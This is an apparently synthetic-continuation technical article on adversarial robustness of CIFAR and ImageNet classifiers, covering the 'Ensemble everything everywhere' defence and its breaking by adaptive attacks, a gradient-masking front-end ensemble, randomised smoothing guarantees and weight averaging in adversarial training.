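The defences so far average over separate networks, altered copies of the image or draws of the weights. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined several of these ideas and also used predictions from the layers within one network. Under AutoAttack, their defence rivalled the best adversarially trained networks. A second ensemble from 2024 scored higher, although its designers knew it was easy to break.

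### Copies, layers and networks in one defence

The defence turns each CIFAR picture into four copies, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The network then receives all four copies at once, enlarged to the same size, as 12 colour channels instead of three. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, several times the attacker's limit of 8/255, or about 0.03.

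Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 on these stacks of copies. They then trained a small linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer and combined the classifiers' predictions into what they call a self-ensemble. Their strongest version combines three self-ensembles from separate training runs.

The defence used several layers because they did not all fail together. When an attack made the last layer classify a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still predicted a dog. Attacks on early layers mainly affected other early layers. But each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment measured how well perturbations transfer between layers. It did not test whether another perturbation within the budget could fool all the layers at once.

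### How CrossMax combines the predictions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted to keep one extreme member from deciding the result, as it can in a plain average of logits. They took the idea for their rule, CrossMax, from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The rule has three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest logit from all of that member's logits.
2. For each class, subtract the highest value that any member now gives it.
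3. For each class, take the median over the members. In a self-ensemble, whose early layers are less accurate, take the third-highest value instead.

The table applies the rule to three members and a picture of a cat. Each cell lists the values for cat, dog and truck.

| Member | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, 0, −2 |
| B | 3, 0, 1 | 0, −3, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
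| C | 5, 2, 2 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −1, −1 |
| Combined | Mean: 4, 1.3, 1 | – | Median: 0, −1, −1 |

Both rules choose "cat". If an attacker raises member C's logit for "truck" from 2 to 20, the mean for "truck" becomes 7 and the plain average wrongly chooses "truck". CrossMax still chooses "cat", and the lead of "cat" over "truck" grows from 1 to 2.

The rule protects much less against a perturbation that affects every member. The next table shows the lead of "cat" over "truck" when the attacker raises the logit for "truck" by the same amount in all three members.

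| Increase in each member's logit for "truck" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead under the plain mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Lead under CrossMax | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The mean and CrossMax fail at the same point, but the correct class's lead falls steadily from the start under the mean, while under CrossMax it stays flat until the first member is about to change its label. A gradient attack on CrossMax that starts at the original picture therefore has no slope to follow in the direction that would succeed.

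This follows from the second subtraction. While all the members still choose "cat", the lead over "truck" is the highest value any member gives "truck" after step 1, minus the median of those values. Its gradient is therefore the difference between two members' gradients. The part those gradients share, which would fool all the members, cancels out, and the attacker is left with the parts specific to single members.

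A small independent test fits this explanation. In *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, Keller Jordan trained ten networks and combined them both with CrossMax and with an ordinary ensemble rule. PGD run directly on the CrossMax ensemble left it 77.8% accurate, and the ordinary ensemble labelled 78.4% of the resulting images correctly. Images made against the ordinary ensemble reduced its accuracy to 2.4% and that of the CrossMax ensemble to 2.2%. With these ten networks, CrossMax kept PGD from finding adversarial images but removed almost none of them. This version used no noisy copies or intermediate layers, so it tests only the CrossMax rule, not the whole defence.

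### The evidence for the defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack intended for random classifiers. The table shows their results at 8/255. The last row adds brief adversarial training on FGSM images.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
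| Self-ensemble | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
| Three self-ensembles, adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |

The best entries on RobustBench at the time had 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 comparison is imprecise because it rests on 128 images, which leaves a margin of error of seven or eight points either way. The figures also appear to come from classifying the finished images again, with new random draws. The accuracy recorded after the two component attacks was lower, at 68.75% for three self-ensembles without adversarial training.

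The pictures the attacks produced were more persuasive. A perturbation against an ordinary network looks like noise. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128/255 and followed their network's gradient from "pear" towards "apple", the attack drew an edge that divided the pear into two apples. The same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target classes from a plain grey square. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network whose adversarial images usually make sense to people will be robust.

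The experiments in the defence's own paper give a reason to doubt that recognisable perturbations are evidence of robustness. Attacks on ordinary classifiers, which have no robustness, also produced recognisable pictures when the perturbation was written as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, with some added noise and shifting. Using many resolutions can therefore make a perturbation look meaningful without making the classifier robust. In the defence, a gradient that passes back through the 4 by 4 copy of the image moves whole blocks of pixels together, which favours shapes over speckle. Even if following the gradient for 400 large steps produces a picture of an apple, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel in some other direction may still fool the classifier.

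Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for gradient masking by replacing the final step of CrossMax with a mean. On a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But the altered version kept the random noise and the second subtraction, which makes gradients cancel. A more direct check is to make adversarial images against a plain average and test the full defence on them.

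### Five steps from 62% to 11%

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) made that check when they re-tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that the loss surface around an image was jagged, with many small peaks on which a gradient attack can get stuck. The original attack also found the planted adversarial images in only 60% of unit tests. They then changed the attack step by step. The table gives the defence's accuracy at 8/255 from their corrected version of February 2025, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*.

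| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that takes a plain mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each picture, including a second attack based on APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Each change addresses a different obstacle:

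- **More steps** help on a jagged surface because each step gains little and many go astray. APGD may suffer more than PGD here, because it can shrink its step size long before the search is close to a maximum.
- **The plain mean** removes the cancelling gradients and the jumps that occur when a different member takes the middle position. The copy has the same weights as the defence, so images made on it transfer well.
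- **EOT** averages out the noise, shifts and colour changes.
- **Tuning** adapts the remaining settings to this defence. It brought 16 points on CIFAR-10 and about six on CIFAR-100.

The order in which the changes were added affects how much each seems to contribute. EOT gained only three to five points, but it was added after the plain mean had removed one large source of misleading gradients. Tuning might have achieved little if the attack had still followed CrossMax's gradient.

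The final figures are above an ordinary network's 0% but far below the averages of 53% and 32% for the adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's comparison.

### An error in the first re-test

The first version of the re-test, from November 2024, reported an accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced this result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture, so the changes added up. In Fort's replication, the largest change was 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, which is 20 times the limit.

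Fort reported the bug in December 2024. Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, two of the researchers behind the re-test, acknowledged it within days and thanked him in the corrected version. The correction raised the result from near zero to 11% and 14%, so the bug accounted for only part of the failure.

Fort's reply also defends a stronger version of the network, which combines all 54 layers described in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues had used a smaller public demonstration. Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% for the stronger version on CIFAR-100 under attacks that stay within the budget. That is better than 13.6%, but less than half of the 46% to 48% first reported for this kind of network. The reply doesn't describe the attack in enough detail to tell whether it was as strong as the corrected one.

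Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed two attacked pictures and a list of classes. Most of the audience agreed with the network that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. This is a fair criticism of using a fixed perturbation budget on tiny pictures, but two selected examples cannot show how often it happens. The audience also chose from a short list, and there are no reported answers for the unaltered pictures. Ambiguous pictures would lower other networks' scores too, so they do not easily explain why this defence scores so far below the 42.67% of the best adversarially trained network.

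### A front end that changes almost nothing

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built the second ensemble from much simpler parts. They placed a small denoising network, the front end, before an existing classifier. The front end has a skip connection, which adds its input to its output, so it can easily pass a picture on almost unchanged. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on PGD images, for one epoch or less at a learning rate of around one millionth.

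The resulting classifier kept its clean accuracy and became highly resistant to gradient attacks. It doesn't round values or run long loops, and every operation in it has a proper gradient. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical faults and found no infinite or undefined gradients and no sign of vanishing gradients. The most extreme gradient values were one or two orders of magnitude larger than in an ordinary network.

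They show that the front end masks gradients but don't fully explain how. One possibility is that a function can stay very close to its input while its slope varies wildly. For a single pixel value x between 0 and 1, take

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(20,000x)

The output never differs from x by more than 0.001, a quarter of one colour level. But the slope, 1 + 20 cos(20,000x), swings between −19 and 21 and is negative for about 48% of values, so an attacker who multiplies the classifier's gradient by it, as backpropagation does, gets the wrong sign almost half the time. Training could produce such ripples because they make PGD images harmless while the classifier stays frozen, much as one-step adversarial training can produce a network that misleads FGSM.

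The front end's output is nearly equal to its input, so an attacker who knows about the front end can ignore it when computing gradients. Boytsov and colleagues attacked the full model using the gradient of the classifier without the front end, a form of BPDA. They also made adversarial images against the classifier alone and transferred them to the full model.

### Why a random choice stops query-based attacks

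Square Attack needs no gradient, so it still breaks a single network with a front end. To stop it as well, Boytsov and colleagues trained three networks and used one, chosen at random, for each prediction. This random ensemble does no averaging. For ResNet-18 networks with ordinary training, the table shows accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by comparing losses at nearby points.

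| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end stops gradient attacks but leaves query-based attacks almost fully effective, and the random choice does the reverse. A designer who tests either part alone with a full set of attacks would therefore see it fail. When the two parts are combined, adversarial images still exist, but neither kind of attack finds them.

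Square Attack keeps a change if it lowers the correct class's lead. Suppose each query goes to one of three members at random, their leads are 3, 5 and 7, and a useful square lowers each lead by 0.2. If the lowest lead so far is 7, the search accepts almost any square, useful or not, when it draws one of the other two members. If the lowest lead is 3, it accepts the useful square only when it draws the first member again, which happens a third of the time. When the search finally gets a wrong label, it may have fooled only one member, and the next prediction uses a different one two times out of three.

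PGD succeeds despite the random choice of member because the members have the same design and similar gradients. A step against one member usually works against the others too, so the steps add up even though each uses a different network.

### What AutoAttack could not detect

Boytsov and colleagues then put classifiers that had received some adversarial training behind the front ends. The next table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 as they added attacks. The last column is for the transfer attack from the bare classifiers. The gradient attacks on the ensembles included EOT.

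| Budget used in training | Classifier | Clean | Gradient attacks | Square Attack added | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | One network | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255 | Random choice of three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 8/255 | One network | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255 | Random choice of three | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The ensemble's 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack would put it 17 points above the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, but its robust accuracy is at most 18.2%. AutoAttack also ranked the two ensembles in the wrong order. The one with weaker adversarial training scored ten points higher under AutoAttack but 27 points lower under the transfer attack. The random choice itself raised accuracy under the transfer attack by at most three points, which is within the margin of error.

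The choice of AutoAttack version is part of the problem. The standard version includes a query-based attack, Square Attack, but does not average gradients over random draws. When it detects a random classifier, it prints a warning that Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and recommends the version for random classifiers. That version averages the gradients but has no query-based attack, so it works only if the gradients are useful. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack to the averaged gradient attacks, and the ensemble still appeared 90.8% accurate.

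Both adapted attacks replaced or removed the part of the defence that spoiled the gradient. One replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, and the other removed the front end. AutoAttack cannot do this because it uses the classifier's gradient as is.

Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built other random ensembles from three different designs, with adversarial training but no front ends. Ensembles trained with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 were still 64% to 67% accurate under ordinary PGD. Their members averaged only 30%, 47% and 52% when PGD attacked them individually, so choosing randomly among different designs made PGD less effective. AutoAttack with EOT reduced the ensembles to 29%, 42% and 47%, slightly below their members' averages under PGD.

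## Which uses of averaging give robustness that has held up?

Two uses of averaging have kept the robustness first reported for them. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, and a mathematical proof guarantees the result whatever method the attacker uses. Weight averaging combines a network's weights from many points in its adversarial training into a single ordinary network, so researchers can test that network directly with standard attacks.

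### The guarantee behind randomised smoothing

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. To classify a picture x, the defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the label that f gives, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move x without changing the winner. With two classes, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

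1. Suppose f gives label A to a share p of the noisy copies of x, where p is above one half. The attacker adds a perturbation of L2 length r, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r.
2. Let t be a copy's distance from x in the direction of the move. The move multiplies the density of copies at t by exp((rt − r²/2)/σ²), which grows with t.
3. The attacker gains most if f gives label B exactly where the density grows most. The worst possible f therefore says A up to some cutoff and B beyond it. For the share of A at x to equal p, the cutoff must be σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.
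4. After the move, this worst f still gives label A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) of the copies. That is more than half as long as r is below σΦ⁻¹(p).

The label is therefore safe within the L2 radius

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With more classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. The table gives the smallest share of votes that the correct label can have after an attack.

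| L2 length of the perturbation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible share | 99% | 91% | 63% | 50% | 25% |

The guarantee is much weaker for the L-infinity norm. Changing each of d pixel values by e gives a perturbation of L2 length e√d. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a radius of 0.58 covers L-infinity changes of up to 0.58/√3,072 ≈ 0.0105, or about 2.7/255, which is a third of the usual budget. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers changes of only 0.4/255, less than half of one colour level.

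R is the largest L2 radius that can be proved from p and σ alone, because some base classifier with the same p fails just beyond it. Smoothing a linear classifier changes none of its labels. The cat detector from earlier sections therefore keeps its decision boundary and all its adversarial images. The formula only gives the exact distance to that boundary, which is 1.62 for a picture with a score of 0.9.

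### Why a better attack cannot overturn it

The proof depends only on how often the base classifier f returns each label. For the same frequencies, the radius is the same even if f rounds its inputs, has a zero gradient or contains a jagged front end. Post-averaging also combined predictions from randomly altered copies, but its designers inferred robustness from failed attacks, and a different attack removed that robustness.

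The remaining uncertainty is statistical, because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by using 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to count how often f returns that label. They then replace p with a lower confidence limit, chosen so that the stated radius is too large at most 0.1% of the time.

If 99% of copies agree in the example, this correction reduces the radius from 0.58 to 0.57 with 100,000 copies and to 0.34 with 100. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a proven radius of only about 3.8σ, so with σ = 0.25 no picture can have one above 0.95.

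The guarantee also applies to the label that would win a vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a classifier in use counts only a limited number. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains when the vote counts for the top two labels are too close, which keeps the chance of returning any label other than the true winner at or below 0.1% per prediction. An attacker who resubmits one picture 1,000 times could still have up to a 63% chance of getting a wrong label at least once. The attacker can also make the classifier abstain most of the time by moving a picture almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote may be nearly even.

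### What the guarantee costs

Proving a radius took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for an ImageNet picture on one graphics card. A prediction without a radius needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered pictures. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one shown. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

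| L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Best noise level σ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 | 49% |
| 1.0 | 57% | 0.50 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 0.50 | 19% |
| 3.0 | 44% | 1.00 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that smoothing can also lower accuracy for another reason: a classifier can solve some tasks perfectly before smoothing but not after it. Suppose one pixel value decides the label, and f outputs "dog" between 0.4 and 0.6 and "cat" on both sides. At 0.5, the middle of the dog region, noise with σ = 0.1 leaves 68% of copies in that region, but noise with σ = 0.25 leaves only 31%. With the larger noise, the smoothed classifier therefore labels every image "cat".

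The base classifier must also learn to recognise noisy pictures, which ordinary training doesn't include, so Cohen and colleagues add the same kind of noise to the training pictures. Gao and colleagues found that smoothing was ineffective without this training, and that the training alone made networks harder to attack. Much of the robustness may therefore come from the training, while the vote makes it provable. However, the unsmoothed network's robustness has been tested only with attacks, so it is less certain than the smoothed classifier's guarantee.

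### Better base classifiers

The guarantee holds for any f, so researchers can improve the result with a classifier that is more often right under noise. In 2019, Salman and colleagues trained f on adversarial images made against the smoothed classifier. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided noise training by removing the noise before classification. They used a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. Such a model expects a picture scaled by √α plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − α), so they chose the setting that satisfies

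σ² = (1 − α) / α

For σ = 0.5 on the model's own pixel scale, α is 0.8. The program scales the noisy picture, runs one denoising step and passes the result to an existing classifier. A single step was more accurate than the usual long sequence of steps, perhaps because each extra step adds new noise and loses information about the original.

On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the method's certified accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 33% for an earlier method that required training a denoiser. Part of the difference came from a stronger classifier, with 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy on clean pictures before smoothing. The method was weaker at large radii, with a certified accuracy of 13.1% at a radius of 3, while the adversarially trained classifier of Salman and colleagues reached 20%.

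Two later methods gave higher figures. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier f. The program measures the model's error in reconstructing the picture when given each class as input, then chooses the class with the smallest error. The most accurate version takes at least 100 million network evaluations per CIFAR-10 picture, because it uses 10,000 noisy copies at each of 1,000 noise levels for each of ten classes.

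The denoiser's output can differ from the original picture in ways that the classifier never saw in training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with adversarial training in which the attacker controls the noise. The method searches for noise that leads the denoiser to make especially harmful mistakes, then fine-tunes the classifier on the resulting pictures.

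The table shows certified accuracy in per cent at several L2 radii. Each figure is the best result across the noise levels the researchers tried. The CIFAR-10 figures for the 2022 method include fine-tuning.

| Base classifier | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| Adversarial training, 2019 | 67.4 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
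| Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 71.1 | 38.1 |
| Diffusion model as classifier, 2024 | 82.2 | 70.7 | 54.5 | – | – |
| Denoiser with adversarial noise, 2025 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 74 | 56 |

The 2025 method reached 64% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.0. Its ImageNet results come from only 100 pictures, so the margin of error is about nine points either way. In their own comparison, Hedayatnia and colleagues found that fine-tuning on adversarial noise instead of random noise added five to seven points at radii of 0.5 to 1.5. The improvement is plausible, but the 74% figure does not clearly beat the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 pictures.

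Robustness can also be proved without noise or voting. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network whose output cannot move further than its input, measured in L2 distance, so a large enough lead for one class guarantees the label. The proof is exact, but certified accuracy is lower. On ImageNet, it was 22.4% at a radius of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, it was 68.6% at a radius of 0.28, while the diffusion classifier reached 82.2% at 0.25.

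### Adapting the noise to the picture

A single noise level, σ, works badly for some images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed classifier to choose σ and another to choose the label. An attacker might change the choice of σ, so the first classifier needs its own radius, and the prediction's radius is the smaller of the two. Sun and colleagues verified their theoretical results with the proof checker Lean.

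On CIFAR-10, their method handles both small and large radii, which no fixed noise level does well. It takes 22.6 seconds per picture, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing. On ImageNet, they report gains of 9% to 17% over an earlier adaptive method, but a fixed σ of 0.5 did better than their method at every radius they list from 0.5 to 1.5. At a radius of 0.5, for example, certified accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed σ and 60.6% with their method. At a radius of 2.0, it was zero with a fixed σ of 0.5, 17.0% with their method and 24.0% with a fixed σ of 1.0.

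*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) addresses the L-infinity problem. Earlier proofs show that a large family of noise distributions cannot avoid the factor √d, so the method reduces the number of pixels that matter. It first uses a noisy copy of the image to compute a mask that keeps the relevant parts. The second step uses only those parts, with less noise. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixel values and sets the rest to zero, the second step needs half the noise standard deviation for the same protection.

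The mask helps against an L-infinity attacker, who cannot move unused perturbation budget from hidden pixels to visible ones. It gives no such benefit against an L2 attacker, who can. The two noisy looks together reveal as much about an attacker's perturbation as one look with noise σ, where 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², so choosing the mask based on the image does not further weaken the guarantee. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

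*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the number of noisy copies needed by replacing much of the sampling with a formula for how noise passes through a locally linear version of the network. It reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

### Averaging weights during adversarial training

Randomised smoothing averages predictions, while weight averaging averages the network's weights during training. It deals with robust overfitting, a problem in adversarial training that Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described in 2020. After a certain point in training, the network becomes more robust on its training pictures but less robust on new ones. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting is gradual and occurs even when the network trains against strong multi-step attacks.

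Hu and colleagues had a related problem when they enlarged their certified networks from 64 million to 256 million weights. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute the fall to robust overfitting on a small training set.

To average the weights, the program keeps a second copy of them and updates it after each training step:

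θ_avg ← τ θ_avg + (1 − τ) θ

Here θ is the current weights, and τ is often 0.995. The attack used in training targets θ, and the finished network uses θ_avg. With this τ, the weights from 200 steps ago count about 37% as much as the current ones.

The average helps if the weights jump around a good solution as the network adapts to one batch of adversarial images after another. If each step's deviation from that solution were independent, the average would have a typical deviation of

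√((1 − τ) / (1 + τ)) ≈ 5%

of the original. Real deviations last for many steps, so less of them cancels. A steady drift does not cancel at all, and the average simply follows about 200 steps behind. With 50,000 training pictures in batches of 128, that is half of one pass through the data. Averaging can therefore smooth out what the network learned from its latest batches, but it cannot stop overfitting that continues over dozens of passes. For that, designers stop training early or add data.

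Weight averaging improves robustness modestly when training is otherwise stable. Tianlong Chen and colleagues combined it with softened training labels in 2021 and reported 0.22 to 2.03 points more robust accuracy across several datasets and training methods, but averaging accounts for only part of that gain. Averaging helps more when training is otherwise unstable. In Pan's one-step experiments, the averaged weights stayed robust while the robustness of the current weights collapsed. The benefit also depends on the training data. Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues found in 2021 that cropping and mixing training images improved robustness much more when they also averaged the weights.

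### Mixing the weights of several robust networks

A designer can also average the final weights of separate networks, a method known as a model soup. This works only if the networks are closely related. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x

Suppose a network with two hidden units outputs its input, x. The first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the output, but averaging the original and swapped weights makes every weight zero, so the resulting network always outputs 0. Averaging the two networks' predictions would still give x.

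Soups therefore usually start from copies of one trained network. Francesco Croce and colleagues applied the method to robust classifiers in 2023. They fine-tuned a robust network against different norms and mixed the results:

θ = c θ_1 + (1 − c) θ_2

Changing c raised robustness in one norm and lowered it in another, without any training against both norms together. Some mixtures were more robust in a norm than the network specialised in that norm, so mixing can increase robustness as well as shift it between norms.

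Both kinds of weight averaging finish before test time. The resulting network is a single fixed function that predicts in one forward pass, without voting or random draws, so AutoAttack can follow its gradient in the usual way. Adversarial training can still mask gradients, as one-step training sometimes does, but the averaging adds no further obstacle to the attack.

### How much of the best robust accuracy comes from averaging

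The leading networks on RobustBench are adversarially trained. The table shows four CIFAR-10 entries under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The ranks come from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, and the two numbers after "WideResNet" are the network's depth and width.

| First designer and year | Network or training | Rank in June 2026 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, 2020 | Fast one-step training | – | 43.21% |
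| Carmon, 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | – | 59.53% |
| Wang, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, synthetic images | 5 | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 1 | 73.71% |

The figure for Carmon's network comes from RobustBench, and the figures for Wong's and Wang's networks come from *Auto-ART* (2026), which still calls Wang's the state of the art. Bunzel counted 98 CIFAR-10 networks in July 2026, and the newest dates from 2024, so the top figure has not changed for about two years.

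Randomised smoothing cannot match these figures in the L-infinity norm. To guarantee a label against every L-infinity change of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it needs an L2 radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 8.8% at a radius of 1.75. The comparison is closer in the L2 norm, which suits smoothing better. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy in the earlier table is 70.7%, while the 20 networks in Bunzel's L2 comparison average 76.4% under AutoAttack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper limit, so the true difference could be smaller.

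Weight averaging is a common part of recent adversarial training, so the leaderboard figures include some benefit from it. No experiment measures how much each ingredient contributes to the leading network's accuracy. But multi-step training with averaged weights and no extra data reached 50.5% under AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark, 23 points below the top entry. Both networks use the same family of training methods, so averaging explains little of that gap. The main differences are the amount of data, the size of the network and the amount of computation used in training.

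Hu and colleagues measured two of these factors more cleanly, although for certified L2 robustness. Adding synthetic images to the training data of their 256-million-weight network raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.0 points at a radius of 0.14 and by 11.6 points at 0.42. Then doubling the number of weights added another 2.5 and 0.9 points, respectively. Without the extra images, enlarging the network had lowered certified accuracy at the larger radius. If extra data help as much in L-infinity adversarial training, they add several times the one or two points that weight averaging typically adds.
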